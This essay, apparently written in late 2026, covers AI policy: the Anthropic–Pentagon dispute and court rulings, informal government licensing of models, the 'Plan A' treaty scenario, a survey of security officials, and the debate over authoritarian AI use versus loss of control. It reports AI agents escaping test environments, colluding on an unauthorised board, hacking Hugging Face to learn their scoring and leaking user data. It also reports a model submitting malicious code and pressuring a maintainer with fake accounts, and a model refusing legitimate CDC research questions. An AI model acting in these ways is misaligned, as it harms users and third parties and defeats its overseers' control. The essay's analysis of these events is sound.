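Dario Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). It covers several dangers, including rogue AI, biological weapons and tyranny. Amodei argues that autocrats today can be only as cruel as the people who carry out their orders, and that AI would remove this limit. He names four tools that could help someone seize or keep power: swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance of everyone's communications, propaganda tailored to each person, and AI strategists that advise a ruler on every decision.

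He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger because it combines strong AI with an existing surveillance state. He also lists democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. He includes his own company because it controls data centres and powerful models and reaches millions of people every day.

The essay keeps the core of the entente strategy Amodei proposed in 2024. He still wants to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, and to have democracies use AI to defend themselves. The reviewer Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* instead describes a turn from optimism to something more urgent and sober.

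The main change for security policy is that Amodei now gives much more attention to what democracies might do to their own citizens. In 2024 he mostly wrote about how democracies could defeat autocracies. In 2026 he called for a "hard line" against abuses of AI within democracies, with an absolute ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He was less strict about autonomous weapons, which he thought democracies might need for defence, and asked for great caution and strong oversight. He also wanted new laws to protect civil liberties, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

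The two parts of his position are in tension, because a democracy that gains the military superiority he wants will also have the tools he fears. It will be hardest to restrain when it is racing China. Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon about this when he published the essay.

### Two restrictions on Claude

Judge Rita Lin sets out the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance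 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see nor block what the military asked Claude to do.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. The word "lawful" mattered because American law permits much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine millions of such records into detailed profiles. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets.

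Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mistakes could be grave, but it did not oppose such weapons in principle. Its main objection to surveillance was that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that legislators never considered. It also had a technical objection, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened otherwise to either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, adding that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military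 decisions.

### The government's measures

On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department, the health department and many other agencies cut off access within days. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

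Officials' behaviour did not fit the "supply chain risk" label very well. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding flaws in software.

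OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out using them for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and that its safety software and cleared staff would help enforce these limits. After criticism, it added clearer wording on surveillance. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the technical safeguards "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified systems. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported.

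OpenAI's deal suggests that the Pentagon could tolerate some limits. Its dispute with Anthropic was partly about who interprets them. If a contract bans only what the law already bans, the government's lawyers decide what the ban covers. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs in Washington supporting the company. A group that included Saif Khan, who had helped plan the 2022 chip controls, also filed a brief supporting it there.

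Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the two laws differ.

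| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might cause the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | yes | no |
| Why the government acted | to punish criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | made the decision unlawful | made no difference to the outcome |
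| Result | permanent injunction | designation stands |

The appeals court could therefore accept Lin's reading of the law before her and still rule for the government. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Hegseth had tied his deadline to a contract clause, which supports the appeals court's view. The clause explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a company that makes parts for military aircraft from using Claude in its payroll office. This wider ban fits better with Lin's explanation that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and so does Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" when he announced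 the ban.

### Whether Claude was a risk

Michael's memo warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during an operation. This closely resembles Forethought's second route. In court, the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it, and conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. The danger of hidden loyalties is therefore a reason to test every company's models and buy from several suppliers, but a poor reason to exclude only the company that argued about its contract.

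The appeals court relied on a narrower fear, that Anthropic's training might lead Claude to refuse a task when lives depended on it. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had found that the researchers were using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic quickly worked to fix the problem. The evidence also included a report that someone at Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

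These incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. But an army cannot test every situation in advance, and a model trained to refuse some requests will sometimes refuse the wrong ones. A commander could reasonably prefer a model that is less inclined to refuse. The appeals court only had to decide whether the Pentagon's worry was reasonable, which is much easier to establish than whether Claude was dangerous.

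### The dispute in December 2026

The designation upheld in Washington remains in force, so the Pentagon can make its contractors remove Claude from their military work. Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation and the broader measures that accompanied it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

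On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

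The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said the company would not let the military use its software for battlefield management or weapons development, a much broader refusal than the two restrictions in the court record. The blacklisting has not ruined Anthropic, which had gone public the day before the interview at a value of almost $2 trillion.

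Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's products. By 1 December the company had made Claude Mythos 5.2 available to approved public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud service for the US government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months.

### Who should set the limits

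Many people who dislike how Hegseth treated Anthropic still think that a private company should not tell an elected government how to fight, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Another company's head might have worse judgement and refuse, for example, to let the military defend an ally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military something it depends on while keeping control over lawful uses of it. Michael makes a more practical argument. He says that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic suggested that officials phone the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, which no commander would want to do during an attack.

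Anthropic's lawyer answered at the hearing in May that the government can choose not to buy Claude if it does not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On this view, Anthropic limited only what it sold, and the Pentagon remained free to hire a competitor, as it did. This is a good answer while several companies offer models of similar quality. If one company pulled far ahead, its refusal could determine what the military could do, and the argument for overruling it would be much stronger.

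Thayer and Anthropic therefore agree that a company may refuse to sell, but they disagree about what the government may do to it afterwards. Many refusals to cooperate with a government used to come from soldiers and clerks, but a ministry that runs on AI depends on a handful of suppliers. If officials can shut a company out of much of the economy for refusing, they weaken one of the few remaining points at which someone can refuse.

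Even so, contract terms are a weak defence against a leader who wants to seize power. Anthropic cannot see what the military does with Claude, and a leader willing to violate the constitution will ignore a contract too. The restrictions are more useful against a lawful government drifting towards mass surveillance, because it must ask for permission, and a refusal can start a public argument before the surveillance begins.

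Barak thinks neither AI companies nor the AI itself should decide. He doubts that a model could recognise a coup from inside a classified system, where it has only the information its users give it, and he does not want an AI that leaks secrets when it objects to its orders. He wants legislators to set the rules, and he wants courts, Congress and the press to have strong AI of their own to check the government. An AI inspector could read every document in an agency and then have its memory erased, so officials could show it more secrets than they would show a person. Barak's employer won the work that Anthropic lost, but his argument depends instead on Congress passing such laws and the executive letting the inspectors in. He observes that legislators and judges have been much slower to adopt AI than the officials they are supposed to check.

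## Incidents, Plan A and the security debate, spring to December 2026

While Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, other American officials were deciding who could use the company's newest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the White House intervened in its release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that no law let officials block a model, so their leverage was the threat of worsening an already bad relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

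Three months later, AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked real computers. Scenario writers had already described such events, so 2026 offers some evidence on whether governments respond more to scenarios or to actual incidents.

### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

Donald Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May inviting companies to submit their best models for a security review before release, but the White House postponed the signing because of worries about American competitiveness. By the time Trump signed the order on 2 June, officials had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress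 passed a new one.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to perform hacking tasks its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed.

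Access returned after nineteen days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) agreed, calling it "a licensing system in disguise". The label fits June well, when one company lost permission to offer its models and another waited for permission to launch. It is harder to say what has happened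 since, because the administration finished its review framework in August and kept it secret. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the law and national security outlet Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments should review AI models, as they have reviewed other technologies with military uses for decades, but she objects to the secrecy. Export rules for encryption, by contrast, gave companies public thresholds, such as key length, while officials kept their testing methods classified.

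Secret approval could also let a president favor political allies. Conner imagines the White House naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, while the Democratic National Committee gets nothing. This is a mild version of Forethought's third route to a coup, in which a few people have exclusive access to the best AI. Officials adopted the policy to keep powerful models away from hackers, but it also gives the president more control over who has them.

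### The July incidents

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a nonpublic Australian government health portal, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

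The same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the incident was partly a human failure to contain the model.

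These events resemble the part of AI 2027 in which a safety team finds that a model might be able to break into other servers. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the Hugging Face attack as a real loss of control. The agents certainly acted against OpenAI's intentions. But nothing suggests that people were unable to stop them, and cheating on a test falls far short of planning to replace their makers. The incidents are strong evidence that companies cannot yet reliably contain their models, but much weaker evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have.

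A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. None of these responses restricted what a company could train or release.

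### Plan A

On 9 July, twelve days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the AI 2027 team published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which governments avoid both dangers in AI 2027, extinction and permanent rule by a few. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, though they do claim to predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan.

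The deal has five main parts:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones through customer records. The team thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of them.
2. Nearly all chips go into data centres that inspectors from the other country can audit.
3. Companies publish their AI research, which lets dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders.
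4. Governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts while safety research continues, and then let it advance slowly.
5. Each country is able to destroy the other's computing power. America puts its data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, within the rival's reach, and chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted "continue" messages.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives two reasons for wanting such a deal. Its team does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to give up any of it for safety. And if the winner managed to control its AI, a tiny group would command the world's only superintelligences for some months, as a small committee does in AI 2027's gentler ending. The team proposes publishing research and spreading the technology among many companies to avoid this concentration of power.

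Plan A shares one idea with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also proposed keeping AI projects vulnerable to attack. Under the earlier proposal, states would rely on spies and sabotage and only hope for inspections, whereas Plan A starts with inspections and writes the vulnerability into a treaty.

Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why it does not stop AI for good. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a few hidden machines. The team calculates that if China had concealed the missing 1.5% of its chips, it would need a little over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. The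 team thinks the world could safely wait about eleven years, which is the time between the deal and superintelligence in the plan.

The largest political assumption is a wise American president. Alexander says the story simply assumes one, while other governments behave as they plausibly would. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of anything like Plan A at 5% to 20%, and thought a catastrophe would still be about 15% likely if it happened. Tóth Csaba, a reader of the team's announcement, suggested that a president frightened enough to sign such a deal might nationalise the AI companies first, as Aschenbrenner had predicted.

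### What happens if the deal collapses

Plan A slows software but lets computing power grow, because larger models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones that do not. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out the cost. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two factors of ten, and a 10,000-fold increase is four:

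5² = 25 times faster in 2033

5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. A government that feared its rival was about to cheat would have a strong reason to cheat first.

The threat to destroy computers is supposed to prevent this, but Forethought doubts that anyone would carry it out. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear states from attacking, and under Plan A it would also discourage a state from punishing a cheat, because the state would lose its own data centres too. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since enforcing the treaty would return it to a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. By 2040 it would have 20% of the world's computing power and America 35%. If both sides destroyed everything within reach, only chips in protected storage would remain, of which China would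 hold 8% and America 80%. The attacks would also have to cover chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval once they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but Trump's treasury secretary said America and China had agreed in November to leave decisions of this kind to people. Forethought's other suggestion, that governments limit hardware first and let software improve slowly, seems better. Governments can always add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already depend on. Software leaks more easily to secret projects, though, and Forethought is not sure which order is safer. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's contributors considers a collapse of the deal a bigger and more neglected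 risk than secret projects.

Other objections concern whether anyone would sign. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. When American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method in the story, the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until one gives way. Experts would argue about whether a training run was dangerous, whereas a missile launch shows up on radar. Either country might also use its power to wreck the other's economy for unrelated reasons. One of the plan's authors answered that muddling through with full transparency would still be better than the present. That is true, but it would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to make its economy that vulnerable.

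The same critic doubts that China would feel it was losing, since it is perhaps eight months behind in AI but ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. The author replied that whichever side is behind will want a deal more. But the plan works only if both sides want one, and if China catches up, the scenario needs another reason for Beijing to sign.

The plan also creates a privacy problem, because inspectors need to see what the chips are doing. In a world where people consult AI about everything, a government with that access could read nearly everything. According to the critic, the plan guarantees that users' conversations won't be stored on only about one chip in a million, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s compared with up to 100 billion that lack this protection. The author was willing to raise that share greatly and thought the alternatives to the plan would be worse, because fewer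 companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did with it. Openness about research helps expose a company's abuses, but it does much less for citizens whose own government is reading their conversations.

### What security practitioners expect

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 people who work on national security. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. They answered between 30 April and 15 July, after Mythos was announced but before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

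About 63% of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. When respondents chose the three greatest threats AI poses to American security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, 51% automated disinformation and 39% people gradually ceding decisions to AI.

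The institute recruited respondents through professional networks and participants' suggestions rather than at random. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. It warns that the sample may contain too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. A general or diplomat picked at random might answer quite differently. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the project.

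Some of the publicity went beyond the data. At the launch, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But the median estimate was 33%, so most respondents thought this would probably not happen. According to the foreword, a majority of respondents also put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but that majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

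Many respondents also seem to have used "loss of control" to mean something milder than disaster. Only 26% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. The 33% is not an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

The survey also bears on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. While 96% of respondents wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, only 56% would ban lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. Ruling out AI in mass surveillance was the least popular limit on the list, at 52%. Anthropic's two restrictions therefore had narrow majority support in this group.

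Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not measure whether scenarios had influenced anyone. They supplied the terms "AGI-like" and "ASI-like" (superintelligent) themselves, so the answers do not show that officials use them unprompted. Some respondents rejected the terms, and one wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not useful ideas for making policy.

### The autumn of 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He wanted democracies to agree on safety standards and negotiate with China, and promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others did. Sam Altman, Elon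 Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him. Of the four, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and called the fears a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said emergency legislation would make the US lose the race to China. David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

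Sacks had a point, since no law obliges Anthropic to train its next model. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, as the Future of Life Institute had argued in 2023. Sacks also suspected the companies of wanting protection from lawsuits and newer rivals. The companies may well want both, but that does not account for the break-ins that had already happened.

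Some employees resigned without waiting for an agreement. The Center for AI Safety reported in "AISN #81" that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Yoshua Bengio then urged people who care about safety to leave the leading companies. If they did, the companies would lose the staff most likely to object from inside, though outsiders also learn things from public resignations that they could not learn otherwise.

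In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors speed up too. Five days after the report, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Such forecasts also reached military readers through the trade publication Defense One, which ran an article by Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, on 19 November. According to its headline, superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

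On 24 November Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That might protect the public from hackers, but it would widen the gap between the models insiders can use and those available to everyone else, a gap the Plan A team wants governments to limit. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

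### Whether incidents moved policy more than scenarios

The policy of June 2026 is the clearest case so far of AI danger changing a government's decision. An administration that had promised to get out of the industry's way began reviewing models within two months of the Mythos announcement, and withdrew two of them after Amazon's tests. The Center for American Progress and the Atlantic Council attribute these steps to the models' capabilities rather than to any scenario. This dated policy reversal meets the fourth and strongest grade of influence, which AI 2027 never reached.

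Officials, though, responded to the prospect of people using AI to hack. The July incidents, which looked much more like the scenarios about losing control, led to inquiries, letters and a lawsuit but no new federal limit on AI. They probably affected the companies more than the White House, since the calls for a slowdown came within two months of them. After both the incidents and the warnings, Trump gave the race with China as his reason to keep going. On the speed of development, the race narrative outweighed the incidents, although Trump might have seen AI as a race without ever reading a scenario.

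Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping in November may have been a partial change of mind. The timing does not show whether it was, because Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute was already urging officials to raise AI at the preparatory talks with China when the survey was launched, more than a week before Trump called the warnings a hoax.

Arguments can also influence policy slowly, through institutions. LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026) describes how Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June, before the July incidents, to create such an institute. The council was carrying out a commitment from the 2024 Seoul summit. That summit followed the one at Bletchley, where governments had first taken up the extinction warnings of 2023.

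## Which danger should come first

The institutes that Britain and Germany set up to study dangerous AI cannot work on everything, and neither can a legislature or a campaign group. They have to decide whether to deal first with what rulers can already do with AI or with AI that nobody can control. Many writers make a slightly different comparison, between extinction and present harms in general, including biased hiring software and overworked warehouse staff. Their arguments apply only partly to authoritarian use, because an authoritarian government, unlike a company that hires unfairly, has no government above it.

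### The case for starting with authoritarian use

Police in Xinjiang used software to pick out people for detention. Establishing this took no forecast, because journalists could name the platform and count the people it flagged. O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, in the magazine Noema, describes border agencies that use AI to judge whether asylum seekers are telling the truth from their voices and faces. Neither practice requires AGI. O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence suits powerful people, because debating imaginary surveillance is easier than dismantling real surveillance.

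Legislators can also write more specific rules against a known abuse than anyone can yet write for a superintelligence. They can ban the practice, a court can order an agency to stop, and outsiders can check whether the agency has complied. O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies to have real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition or software that predicts crime.

Existing law offers less protection than this suggests. It works best in countries with independent courts, such as the United States, where a judge blocked some of the government's measures against Anthropic. It does not protect Uyghurs, because the Chinese government controls the courts. Even in democracies, the law may permit the surveillance that people fear, which is why the word "lawful" mattered in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

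Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, offer a reason that should also interest people who fear extinction: human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as misaligned AI. They suspect that people who calculate risks neglect such complicated routes, but admit that this needs more research. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems and says it takes long-term risks seriously.

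A ruler who punishes bad news may hear too late that an AI project is going wrong. The Chernobyl disaster offers some support for this. After the reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet government made no national announcement until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. But a dictator also has a strong personal reason to fear an AI that might take over, and can stop a project without persuading voters or shareholders.

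Soon after the extinction statement of May 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year and should use them to address known dangers, including misuse of AI by authoritarian governments. They pointed out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so unlikely. They also expected plenty of warning, because an AI would need automated mines, ships, power stations and chip factories before it could do without people, and people could intervene at each stage.

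The evidence that concern about extinction draws attention from other dangers is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of it among news readers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that only 28 of 2,182 AI safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt with catastrophic risk, so the subject can hardly be taking up most of the field's research. The same study found that none of the papers named Black communities, which suggests that researchers neglect some present victims for reasons other than a focus on catastrophe. Funding may be a better measure than the number of papers. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research, more than the $200 million that ten American foundations announced in 2023 for work on present harms.

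Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that officials spend most of their effort on urgent risks and prepare for existential ones as AI approaches general intelligence. The timetable behind this advice is out of date. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. METR found that by November 2026 AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. An official who accepts the Brookings reasoning should therefore give loss of control a higher priority now than in 2025.

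### The case for starting with loss of control

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, put loss of control first because they think it is the default result of building superintelligence soon and would probably kill everyone. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a new government can free prisoners and switch off surveillance cameras. Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments halt advanced AI together. They want it ready before most people agree that a halt is necessary, because building it takes time and proof of the danger might come too late to act on.

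Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Häggström argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that a superintelligence may pursue goals its makers never intended. He thinks a machine could be far better than people at whatever it takes to seize power, since evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible brain.

Häggström adds that a rogue AI would not need robots if it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. This weakens the argument that people would have plenty of warning. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, but it could already be manipulating them. The lack of automated factories therefore makes early extinction less likely, but it does not prevent an early loss of control.

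He also wants to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term". In 2020, the most ambitious forecast of when AI would transform the world had a median date about three decades away. By 2024, many estimates were under ten years. Calling the danger from such AI "long-term" invites officials to leave it for later. "Near-term" can mislead too, because a government that uses today's surveillance to make its rule permanent does harm that may last for generations.

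Shorter timelines also change the moral argument. Loi and colleagues object to longtermism, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. If one counts everyone who might ever live, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any violation of rights today. Häggström still accepts the core of that argument but is now less keen to use it in public, because people now alive are in danger. As an illustration, if the chance of extinction were 1%, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people now alive would be 80 million.

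That answers only part of the objection. Loi and colleagues also point out, correctly, that such a percentage is a personal judgement, not an observed frequency. But nobody has measured how often rights violations lead to the collapse of civilisation either.

Extinction is clearly harder to reverse than surveillance as it exists today, but the difference is much less clear for a dictatorship whose police, soldiers and officials are all machines, as in the coup scenarios. Barnett and Scher themselves list a stable global dictatorship among the catastrophes to avoid. But people could survive under one, and their descendants might find a way out.

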